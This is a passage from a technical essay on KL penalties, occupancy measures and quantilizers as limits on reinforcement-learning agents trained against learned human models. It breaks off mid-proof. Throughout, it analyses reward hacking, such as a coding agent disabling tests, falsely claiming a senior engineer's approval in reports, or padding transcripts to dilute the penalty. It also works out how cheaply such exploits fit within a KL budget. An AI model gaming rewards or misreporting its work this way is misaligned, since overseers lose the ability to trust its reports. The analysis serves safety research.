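$$\text{KL}\big(P_\pi(x)\,\big\|\,P_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(x)\big) \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

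This is the *data-processing inequality* applied to an agent. The density ratio of a report is a weighted average of the density ratios of all the trajectories that end in it, and averaging evens out the extremes. That argument works for every f-divergence, but the trajectory divergence equals a sum over actions only for KL. The inequality also holds if $x$ depends randomly on the trajectory, for example when a separate model writes a summary of the log, as long as that model works the same way for both policies.

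A developer who keeps the summed action KL below 2 nats also keeps the KL divergence of the reports below 2 nats, without having to estimate how likely any report is. But a limit of 2 nats still allows the probability of an outcome to rise from 10% to 95%.

### The same bound for visited states

An occupancy measure mixes states from all times, but it can be written as the distribution of a function of one trajectory that stops at a random time. Suppose the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each action. Counting steps from 0, it ends right after step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, which is the weight of step $t$ in the occupancy measure. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) shows that the occupancy measure is therefore the distribution of the last state-action pair before the episode stops.

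The stopping probabilities do not depend on the policy, so they cancel, and the KL divergence between the stopped trajectories is the discounted sum of the action divergences. (*Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) proves a general chain rule for random stopping times.) The last state-action pair, whose distribution is the occupancy measure, is part of the stopped trajectory, so by the data-processing inequality the KL divergence between occupancy measures is at most that sum.

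Moulin and Neu (2023), in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*, prove the same bound by a route that makes it easier to see when it is tight. Let $\bar k$ be the average action KL per step, weighted by the learned policy's occupancy. The KL divergence between state-action occupancies equals the KL divergence between state occupancies plus $\bar k$. A visited state is either a starting state, with weight $1-\gamma$, or the result of an earlier state-action pair, with weight $\gamma$. Data processing then makes the state divergence at most $\gamma$ times the state-action divergence. Rearranging gives the upper limit below, and the lower one holds because the state divergence cannot be negative:

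$$\bar k \;\le\; \text{KL}\big(\mu_\pi\,\big\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big) \;\le\; \frac{\bar k}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent that answers a stream of unrelated questions is at the lower limit, because the states it visits do not shift. Token-by-token text is at the upper limit, because each text reveals every token that led to it. For a single reply, $\gamma$ is zero and the two limits are equal.

The agent that might delete its tests falls between them. With deletion probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.002 per step, $\gamma = 0.999$, and a state that records only whether the tests exist, the average action KL is 0.0014 nats, the occupancy KL is 1.00 and the discounted sum is 1.37. The occupancy KL is about 700 times the average but only about 27% smaller than the sum. The 0.37-nat difference from the sum again comes from the timing of the deletion, which the occupancy KL doesn't measure.

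### Tools and random environments

Laidlaw and colleagues prove their token-level equality for deterministic environments in which only one sequence of actions leads to each state. They point out that few environments meet both conditions. A coding agent's environment seems not to be deterministic, because the same action can lead to different states if a test fails at random or a web page has changed.

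But determinism is unnecessary if the state is the full transcript, tool outputs included. Each transcript still has only one possible history, the actions and outputs written in it. The probabilities of the tool outputs cancel from the density ratio, as they do for whole trajectories, and the rest of the token-level proof is unchanged. Liu uses the same cancellation for decision problems with unknown random transitions. Facts that the agent has not seen, such as the contents of a file it never opened, make no difference either, because their probabilities given the transcript do not depend on which policy produced it.

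Some human models, such as SWE-RM, take the entire record of an agent's work as input. The KL divergence of their inputs equals the summed action KL, however many tools the agent uses and however unpredictable those tools are. A developer would therefore gain nothing by training a separate network to estimate the divergence.

The forecast is still right about the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues compare in practice. Their occupancy penalty uses chi-squared, for which the equality fails. Their simulators of traffic, epidemics and blood glucose have states that many histories can lead to. And their action penalty is a per-step average. (So is the one in their theorem that no action penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward.)

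With a fixed $\gamma$, a larger coefficient $\lambda$ compensates for the averaging, but no single coefficient can do so if the training procedure divides each transcript's divergence by that transcript's length. An agent could then reduce the penalty for departing from the base policy by adding steps on which it agrees with that policy, such as rereading files it has already read.

For coding agents, the most common reason the two divergences differ will probably be that the human model receives only a report. The input divergence is then smaller than the action divergence unless, for each report, both policies produce the transcripts that lead to it in the same proportions.

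### What an action penalty charges for

The identity for $\tau$ and $x$ gives the size of the gap by splitting the trajectory divergence into two parts. The *between*-outcome part measures how far training has changed which outcomes occur, and the *within*-outcome part measures how far it has changed how the agent reaches each outcome. An action penalty on the summed KL covers both parts, while an input penalty covers only changes in what the human model reads.

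Suppose a coding agent lists the contents of a directory ten times in an episode and can use either of two equivalent commands each time. The base policy uses the shorter command 90% of the time and the trained agent uses it 10% of the time, but they otherwise behave identically. Each choice contributes 1.76 nats of KL divergence, so the summed action KL is 17.6 nats, even though the files, the test results and the report have exactly the same distribution under both policies. The table compares this case with a single opportunity to delete the tests and with a risky repair.

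| Change in behaviour | Summed action KL | Between outcomes | Within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten choices between equivalent commands, each from 0.9 to 0.1 | 17.6 | 0 | 17.6 |
| One opportunity to delete the tests, taken with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0 |
| A repair that works half the time, attempted with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.054 | 0.139 |

The action penalty charges ten times as much for the harmless switch of commands as for the loss of the tests.

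In the last row, the outcome is whether the program works, which it does only after a successful repair. Training raises the probability of this from 0.25 to 0.40. Most of the penalty on actions comes from episodes that end with a broken program. A third of these included a failed repair under the base policy, and two thirds did after training. If the human model is given only the end result, its input doesn't reflect this difference. But the agent can't avoid the penalty, because it can't attempt only the repairs that will succeed.

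The mismatch is worse for text, because wording takes many tokens and a decision may take only one. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates a model's writing of passages from its decisions about what to do next. If every token shifts by a similar amount $\delta$, the penalty is about $L\delta$ for a passage of $L$ tokens and about $\delta$ for a decision. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own sampled answers. Changing the final answer is enough to get the reward and increases the KL only slightly, while changing the whole chain of reasoning increases it far more, so optimisation tends to concentrate the change on the answer.

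Both arguments assume that tokens shift by comparable amounts, which may not be true. Measuring outcomes would also not increase the penalty for changing an answer, since the penalty is the same in either space if the reasoning stays the same. However, an input penalty ignores changes in the wording around the answer, so a designer could use a larger coefficient on the answer itself.

Imitation methods also differ in how much detail they compare. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes versions that match token-level occupancy, whole responses, or features computed from responses. Its own method, PARED, matches features. If the features were the full response, this would be the same as matching whole responses. With coarser features, the data-processing inequality implies that the divergence between features is no larger than the divergence between whole responses,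 and any property that the features omit can change without increasing the measured divergence.

### When optimisation removes the difference

A charge for harmless rewording matters only if training rewords. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, use the split to show that an ideal optimiser would not. They sort a model's replies into classes according to the next step that each reply selects, and the reward depends only on the class. Any change within a class would then cost KL and earn nothing. If the optimiser can choose any distribution over replies, it keeps the base policy's proportions within each class and changes only the probabilities of the classes:

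$$P^*(x) = \frac{P_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}}{\sum_{x'}P_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(x')\,e^{r(x')/\lambda}}.$$

Here $x$ is the class and $r$ is its reward. A KL penalty on inputs with the same $\lambda$ gives exactly the same probabilities. In this ideal case, the human model's inputs have the same distribution whether the designer penalises the whole reply or only the part the human model reads.

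Song and Zhu tested the formula by training the language model Qwen3.5-9B to pick the next safety test from a fixed set and, in a separate task, the next check in a physics problem. They used the initial model's choices in the formula to predict how the probabilities would change, and the predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.76 and 0.89. The fit required treating the penalty as about three times its nominal value, which they attribute to training that stopped short of the optimum. They measured changes in the classes but not in the wording within them, so the result supports the formula for outcomes but doesn't show whether the wording stays the same. Because the same neural network parameters produce both, training that changes the outcomes probably changes the wording at least sometimes.

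Switching to an input penalty does not necessarily free the agent to improve, as a simple case in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes clear. A model answers correctly with probability $q$ before training and earns 1 for a correct answer. With a KL penalty on the full reply, the ideal optimum is a probability of

$$\sigma\Big(\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big).$$

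For $q = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 0.65, well short of 1. The proportions among correct answers and among incorrect ones don't change, so the entire shortfall comes from the part between outcomes. A penalty based only on whether the answer was correct would cause the same shortfall.

The remedy in that paper, CoKL, is close to the opposite of an input penalty. It lets the total probability of a correct answer change and penalises only changes in the proportions among correct answers (with the two policies swapped in the KL divergence). CoKL is designed to preserve skills, and it did this well. Across three sizes of Qwen3 trained on mathematics and then on chat, its combined score beat the best alternative by 1.4 to 2.4 points, on a scale where 100 means the model fully retained mathematics and fully learned chat.

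For a human model, however, the part of the penalty that measures changes in outcomes is the one worth keeping, since it limits how far the model's inputs move from its training distribution. The experiments cannot show what a designer loses by dropping this part, because a reward model also graded the chat replies in the final evaluation.

When the environment is random, the agent may be unable to reach the ideal optimum. In the repair example, the way to raise the share of working programs from 0.25 to 0.40 with the smallest penalty would be to make every trajectory with a working program 1.6 times as likely and every other trajectory 0.8 times as likely. But the agent controls only whether it attempts a repair, so failed attempts also become 1.6 times as likely. If it has twenty such opportunities, a transcript in which all twenty attempts fail becomes $1.6^{20}$, or about 12,000, times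 as likely as under the base policy, despite its low score.

In a deterministic environment where total reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no trajectory more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely, which is 7.4 for $\lambda = 0.5$. Liu notes that this argument fails when transitions are random, and proves a weaker bound on the ratio that loosens as the event becomes rarer under the optimal policy. So even when the human model reads the full transcript and the two KL penalties agree exactly, randomness in the environment can give it inputs that were extremely rare in its training data.

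## What can go wrong while the penalty on actions stays small?

A limit on the summed KL divergence covers every outcome of an episode, however long the episode is. But KL is an average of log density ratios, so it can stay small even when the ratio for one bad outcome is very large. The penalty also measures departure from a base policy, which may be a poor guide to what a trusted person would do.

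### The cost of a rare event

Suppose the base coding agent claims in one of every 22,000 reports that a senior engineer has already approved the work. Among 60,000 rated reports, about three would contain the claim, so the human model has had almost no data on how people rate such reports. If it happens to score them very highly, how much KL from the base agent does the agent need to exploit the error?

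Let $p$ be the event's probability under the base policy. The cheapest way to make the event certain is to drop every trajectory without it and keep the base policy's proportions among the rest. Each remaining trajectory becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the summed KL is

$$\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.000045$, or one in 22,000, the penalty is 10 nats. Over 300 steps, this averages 0.033 nats per step, which is less than the penalty for disabling a test with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1.

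Making the event merely more common is far cheaper. Raising its probability from $p$ to $\alpha$ costs

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

The penalty is 0.67 nats if the false claim of approval has a probability of 10%. At 1%, the penalty is 0.044 nats, even though the claim is then 220 times as common as before.

Whether making the claim is worth the penalty depends on the coefficient $\lambda$. If reports with the claim score $\Delta$ points more than all others, the optimal policy multiplies the base policy's odds of making the claim by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$. The claim then appears in 12% of reports when $\Delta = 8\lambda$, in half of them at $10\lambda$ and in 88% at $12\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, a scoring error of half a point is enough to put it in half of all reports. Training is also likely to sample the claim, even though it is rare under the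 base policy. In two million episodes, the number Ziegler and colleagues ran, the base policy alone would produce it about ninety times.

### Rare outcomes with enormous scores

If the error is large enough, the agent can exploit it so rarely that the KL is close to zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for scores with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a score above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

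$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,\Pr(\text{score} > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } a>0.$$

If a distribution of scores is heavy-tailed and has a finite average, then for every target $M$ and every $\epsilon > 0$ there is another distribution whose average exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from the first is below $\epsilon$.

To construct it, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping the proportions above and below the threshold as they were. Scores above $t$ now contribute at least $(c/t)\times t = c$ to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

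$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{score}>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty goes to zero as the threshold rises. The penalty levels off if the tail is exponential, because the logarithm is then proportional to $t$. The table shows the penalty in both cases for $c = 10$, using a base probability of exceeding $t$ of $t^{-3}$ for the heavy tail and $e^{-t}$ for the exponential one. The average score rises by about 15 points with the heavy tail and by 10 with the exponential tail.

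| Threshold $t$ | Share of episodes above it after the change | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to policies in deterministic environments where the score depends only on the final state, as when a language model writes text. They multiply each trajectory's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. The summed action KL then equals the KL between the two score distributions, by the chain rule, so it is also small.

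If the true reward is light-tailed, its average must return to the base policy's level as the KL goes to zero, even while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If harm is heavy-tailed, the same construction shows that a tiny KL puts no limit on the average harm either. Measuring KL on visited states would not help, because the weakness is in the KL divergence itself. This is a reason to use the chi-squared divergence on those states instead.

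The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the last row of the table, the agent relies on outcomes with a base probability of $10^{-18}$, which an agent that learns by trial and error will practically never encounter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same distinction. It defines the largest overestimate available within a given distance of the base policy as a capacity, and does not predict what an optimiser will do.

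If the coefficient is fixed, Kwa and colleagues think the KL is more likely to grow along with the score than to vanish. They are more worried about training that adjusts the coefficient to hold the KL near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In their informal model, the agent can change the quality of its ordinary work, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits raise the KL, so the agent must offset them by exploiting less often or by lowering the quality of its ordinary work. Once exploits supply most of the score, lowering quality reduces the score less than exploiting less often does.

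### Light-tailed and bounded errors

Light tails rule out catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for a light-tailed quantity, limiting the KL also limits how far the average can move, and that this movement goes to zero as the KL does. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$, a KL of $d$ nats can raise the average error by at most $s\sqrt{2d}$, which is 0.2 standard deviations for 0.02 nats and 4.5 for 10 nats. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* assumes this kind of guarantee when it uses distance from the base policy to limit overestimates. It needs a known function of the distance that the error never exceeds, and no such function exists when errors are heavy-tailed and the distance is KL.

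A stronger theorem applies when the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. The optimal policy's true reward then grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The optimal policy multiplies each outcome's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the true reward plus the error. This is the product of one factor for the true reward and one for the error. Because the two are independent, the first factor raises the true reward regardless of the error. The tails must be thin enough for an optimal policy to exist, like those of a normal distribution. If the error has an exponential tail, the penalised score has no maximum once $\lambda$ is small enough.

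The doubtful assumption is that the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but its variance is 4 when quality is within one unit of the average and zero otherwise. Almost all very high scores then come from mediocre outputs with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise quality by more than one unit.

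To see which case real reward models resemble, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The distributions of scores looked roughly normal, except that the shape of the larger model's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. Because the chat model would almost never produce the best sequence they found, a policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and would gain only about 0.02 points.

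The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the errors could be heavy-tailed even if the scores are light-tailed. But heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between error and quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

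A developer can also clip the score to a fixed range. This removes the heavy tail, but it misstates the goal if the true reward is heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped profits, for example, may get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Clipping also doesn't increase the penalty for making rare events more likely. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the optimal policy may still make an outcome up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely.

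### A base policy that only imitates

So far we have assumed that the base policy is trustworthy. In practice it is usually a model that predicts what people would write or do, and we trust the people rather than the model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ask whether an agent that stays close to the model also stays close to what those people would do.

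An agent can incur little or no penalty and still do things that the humans its base model imitates would never do. Suppose engineers never disable a failing test and the base model does so with probability 0.0001. The KL divergence from the engineers to the model is 0.0001 nats, so the model is an excellent imitator by the standard used in training. If an agent copies the model exactly, the KL divergence from the agent to the model is zero, but the divergence from the agent to the engineers is infinite, because the agent sometimes disables a test and they never do. Training the base model makes the first divergence small and the penalty makes the second small, but neither limits the third.

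A careful predictor has good reason to leave such probabilities above zero, as Cohen and colleagues show for an idealised one. Their predictor considers every computer program that could be generating the engineers' actions. It gives each program a starting weight of $2^{-\text{length in bits}}$ and updates the weights on the data by Bayes' rule. For any program that predicts the engineers well, there is another that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts whatever actions would maximise the agent's score. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so their relative weight depends only on how much longer the second program is. If it is $\Delta$ bits longer, the switch keeps a probability of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$. By the $\ln(1/p)$ rule, the agent can then make the switch for a penalty of about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats and pursue its score for the rest of its existence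 with no further penalty.

The extra bits have to describe the event, the score and a search for high-scoring actions. Cohen and colleagues consider the constant part of this small, but code for a planner could still run to hundreds of bits, which is far more than 10 nats. More troublingly, the theorem's bound does not depend on the length of the task or the amount of training data. More data helps only because simple events will already have occurred in it, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. The length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

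In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines. Mixtral was also the base policy for the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was. The researchers could not find a penalty coefficient that worked, so they designed the agent's network to keep the KL for the whole episode within a limit of 10 or 20 nats.

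The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and silence lets more replies fit within the 256-token limit. Most of the KL came from the first few empty turns. After that, the transcript already showed two people not talking, and Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added little KL. With 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single spacing, which fitted in still more replies. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained base model's over the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

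Lengthening the conversation under the same KL budget lowered the average KL per token, but empty turns remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A departure that changes the base model's next predictions can affect the rest of the episode, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total KL rather than the average. They also doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e^10) has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agents were more than 10 nats away from the people Mixtral imitates.

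They acknowledge that the experiment does not test the theorem itself, because the idealised predictor cannot be built and both Mixtral and their training were too weak. Silence was simple and scored well, but the theorem requires behaviour that is simple because it is optimal, and silence was not simple for that reason. The experiment does support the claim that a predictive model allows simple behaviour that people would not show, and that training can find it.

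The proposed remedy is a pessimistic base model, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models put the probability of disabling the test at 0.01, 0.001 and 0, and the probability of repairing the code at 0.99, 0.999 and 1. The pessimistic model uses 0 for disabling and 0.99 for repairing, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.01. As long as the set includes the true model, the pessimistic probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's own, so any agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic model is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator.

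A finite budget therefore rules out disabling tests if the demonstrator never does it, but 10 nats are enough to make it certain if the demonstrator does it once in 22,000 opportunities. The model's requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute such a model at scale. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a small ensemble of ordinary models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

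### Overconfidence in unfamiliar states

A base policy can also rule out too many actions. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose base policy was a neural network trained to copy an expert. For each state, the network outputs the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of a normal distribution over actions. In their tests, the standard deviation collapsed towards zero in states far from any demonstration. It should have grown there, because the network's predictions are unreliable in those states.

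For an agent whose own mean action is $\mu$, the KL penalty contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

If the means differ by 0.1, this is 0.5 nats when $\sigma_0 = 0.1$ and 5,000 nats when $\sigma_0 = 0.001$. The penalty therefore pulls the agent hardest towards the base policy where that policy's predictions are worst, and training became slow and unstable. Setting a minimum for $\sigma_0$ would limit the size of the penalty, but the penalty would still pull the agent towards bad predictions. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, and the agents learned substantially better on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

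Rudner and colleagues wanted faster learning from a reward they trusted, so it made sense to relax the penalty in unfamiliar states. That remedy is unsuitable for a human model, which is least reliable in those same states. If the base policy is appropriately uncertain there, the agent incurs little penalty for acting on the human model's errors. Greater caution has to come from something other than the spread of the base policy's predictions, such as the requests for help in the pessimistic model.

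### Natural sentences and free plans

The opening post of *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, an online forum discussion about language models, gives the example of an AI system that must get someone out of a burning building and finds that blowing up the building is quickest. The post suggests that modern training makes such solutions less likely, because each update limits the change in action probabilities and so favours strategies like those that have already worked. It concedes that developers would really want to limit the change in outcomes. A reply argues that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, so it keeps the text from turning into gibberish but still lets the model write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant cheating.

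The arithmetic mostly supports the reply. If the base policy would adopt a plan to cheat in one episode in a thousand, adopting it every time adds 6.9 nats to the KL penalty. What the agent then writes to carry out the plan adds nothing further, provided that it writes what the base policy would have written with the same plan. By comparison, two hundred tokens of gibberish at 5 nats each add 1,000 nats. But a plan with a base probability of $e^{-50}$ adds 50 nats, as much as an equally improbable sentence. How well the penalty restrains bad plans therefore depends on how improbable they are under the base policy, and the human text it was trained on probably describes many ways to cheat.

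The difference is largest when a few tokens decide the score. *Don't Peek at the Answer* argues, for example, that a KL penalty concentrates change on the final answer. In its experiments with majority-vote rewards, accuracy first rose and then fell sharply, until the models gave the same answer to whole batches of different problems.

This collapse does not confirm the argument, because the penalty was too weak to matter much. With a coefficient of 0.005, the penalty for raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to certainty is about 0.035 points, against a reward of 1 for agreement. Another part of the paper's analysis explains the collapse without KL. Because problems share parameters, an answer that wins on one problem becomes more likely on all of them. Excluding the answer tokens from the training updates prevented the collapse. Across a set of benchmarks, one 7-billion-parameter model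 then averaged 43.3%, compared with 41.4% under majority voting and 43.9% when trained on the correct answers. With a human model, the decisive tokens might be a report's statement that all tests passed. But excluding them from training would also prevent the agent from learning directly when that statement is true.

### Capping the density ratio

Total variation would be a worse safeguard than KL. A total variation limit of 0.05 allows the agent, in 5% of episodes, to do something the base policy never does, whereas any finite KL limit forbids it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation limit, the best-scoring policy raises the probability only of score-maximising actions, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

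A stricter alternative is to limit the density ratio itself, so that nothing becomes more than $M$ times as likely as under the base policy. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which does this. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top share $q$, in the base policy's proportions, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base policy, whatever the unknown cost is.

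That quantilizer has a KL of $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats from its base policy, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats allows much larger changes than the quantilizer's cap does. The false claim of approval could rise from one report in 22,000 to 29% of reports under the KL limit, but only to one in 2,200 under the cap. In the heavy-tailed example, where scores averaged 1.5, the KL limit allows any average at all, while the cap allows at most 3.2. The cap also guarantees that the human model's average absolute error on the trained agent's reports is at most ten times its error on the base policy's reports, which can be measured. If that measured error is 0.1 points, the error on the trained agent's reports is at most 1 point.

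The cap has to apply to whole trajectories. If no trajectory becomes more than $M$ times as likely, neither does any report, end state or other outcome, because an outcome's density ratio is an average of its trajectories' ratios. Caps on single steps multiply, so a cap of 1.1 per step allows a factor of $1.1^{100}$, about 13,800, after 100 steps. To guarantee a factor of at most 10 over 100 steps, the developer would need a cap of 1.023 per step. MIRI notes the same weakness when it reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

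LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A common method comes close to it: generate $n$ outputs from the base policy and keep the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the resulting density relative to the base policy as $n u^{n-1}$, where $u$ between 0 and 1 is an output's rank by score under the base policy. This method therefore makes no output more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. A coding agent would have to run the whole task $n$ times in separate copies of the environment and keep one finished result. The cap then covers the complete trajectory, including random test failures, but a cap of 100 requires 100 runs of every task. True reward can still rise and then fall as $n$ grows, and the paper works out when this happens.

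A cap also preserves the base policy's faults and can make them more frequent. If the base policy causes a disaster in one episode in a thousand, a cap of 10 allows one in a hundred. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the quantilizer's guarantee on true reward also requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Without that limit, the base policy's average true reward might look acceptable only because very good actions that the proxy underrates offset disastrous ones, and the quantilizer might select the disastrous ones.

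Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxy rewards, such as scoring a hopping robot by how far it leans forward. Agents that simply maximised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and did poorly on the true reward. The quantilizers, trained to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than those agents in every task. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, when trained on the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, even in a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied in theory. A network trained on a small set of demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, and the guarantee does not cover the approximation error.

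For long tasks, a cap on whole trajectories may forbid more than necessary. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes that the unknown cost adds up step by step, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for choosing a policy. If the cost of a step depends only on the current state and action, the order of events no longer matters, and a cap on the ratio of occupancy measures is enough. If the agent spends at most $M$ times as much discounted time in each state-action pair as the base policy does, its expected cost is at most $M$ times the base policy's for every possible cost of this kind.

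## How does a penalty on visited states work, and what does it guarantee?

A cap of $M$ on the ratio of occupancy measures rules out any policy that visits some state more than $M$ times as often as the base policy does, even if the policy is good. A penalty on the divergence between occupancy measures allows such visits but lowers the agent's objective as the divergence grows. With the right divergence, the penalty also gives a lower bound on the agent's true reward, although a developer can only estimate that bound from samples.

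### From policy updates to base policies

Penalties on visited states began as a way to keep a learner close to its own data. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, worried that a learner that looks only at estimated reward will abandon any state in which it has so far tried only bad actions. They therefore limited each update by requiring

$$\text{KL}\big(\mu_\pi\,\big\|\,q\big) \le \epsilon,$$

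where $q(s,a)$ is the share of the collected data in which the agent was in state $s$ and took action $a$. Staying close to the data also means depending on it. When a simulated robot learned which table-tennis stroke to choose, a starting policy that succeeded 24% of the time improved only to about 39%, while a better start led to 59%.

Five years later, Schulman and colleagues limited only the conditional distribution, the probabilities of actions in each state. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, showed how the two approaches are related. If $A$ is the advantage of an action in the penalised problem, which differs between the two penalties, the best next policy satisfies

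$$\mu_{\text{new}}(s,a) \propto \mu_{\text{old}}(s,a)\,e^{A(s,a)/\lambda} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

The left-hand formula is for the joint penalty, which applies to changes in both how often the agent visits a state and what it does there. The right-hand formula is for the conditional penalty, which applies only to changes in what the agent does in a state. Neu and colleagues also show that the exact version of Schulman and colleagues' update converges to the policy with the highest reward, even though it ignores the shift in visited states.

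Convergence to that policy is desirable only if the reward is right, because both methods measure each update from the previous policy and so don't limit the total change. Neu and colleagues also tried a fixed reference policy with a fixed coefficient in a small grid world. The agent never found the best route, and they concluded that the combination was a bad choice. Laidlaw and colleagues still combine a joint penalty with a fixed base policy, because the reward they optimise may be wrong.

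### Correlated proxies

To prove anything about true reward, one has to assume some connection between it and the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues assume a correlation under the base policy. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits, and standardise both rewards:

$$Z = \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \tilde Z = \frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}.$$

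The proxy is *$r$-correlated* with the true reward if $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}[Z\tilde Z] = r$ for some $r > 0$. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In the traffic simulator, the true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated when cars behave like human drivers. A car optimised for the proxy stops permanently on the slip road, so traffic on the motorway flows freely and average speed rises while the cars behind it wait forever. The proxy still meets the definition because human drivers hardly ever do this, and the proxy's values in states the base policy hardly ever visits have almost no effect on the correlation.

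A learned reward satisfies the definition if it is accurate enough on the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on that behaviour is at most $\epsilon$ times the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$. For example, if the error is a fifth of the variance, the correlation is at least 0.8. For a human model, this error includes the raters' own mistakes.

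### The guarantee and its proof

Let $\tilde g$ be the learned policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, and $g$ its gain in true reward, in units of $\sigma_R$. If the learned policy visits only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits with some probability, then

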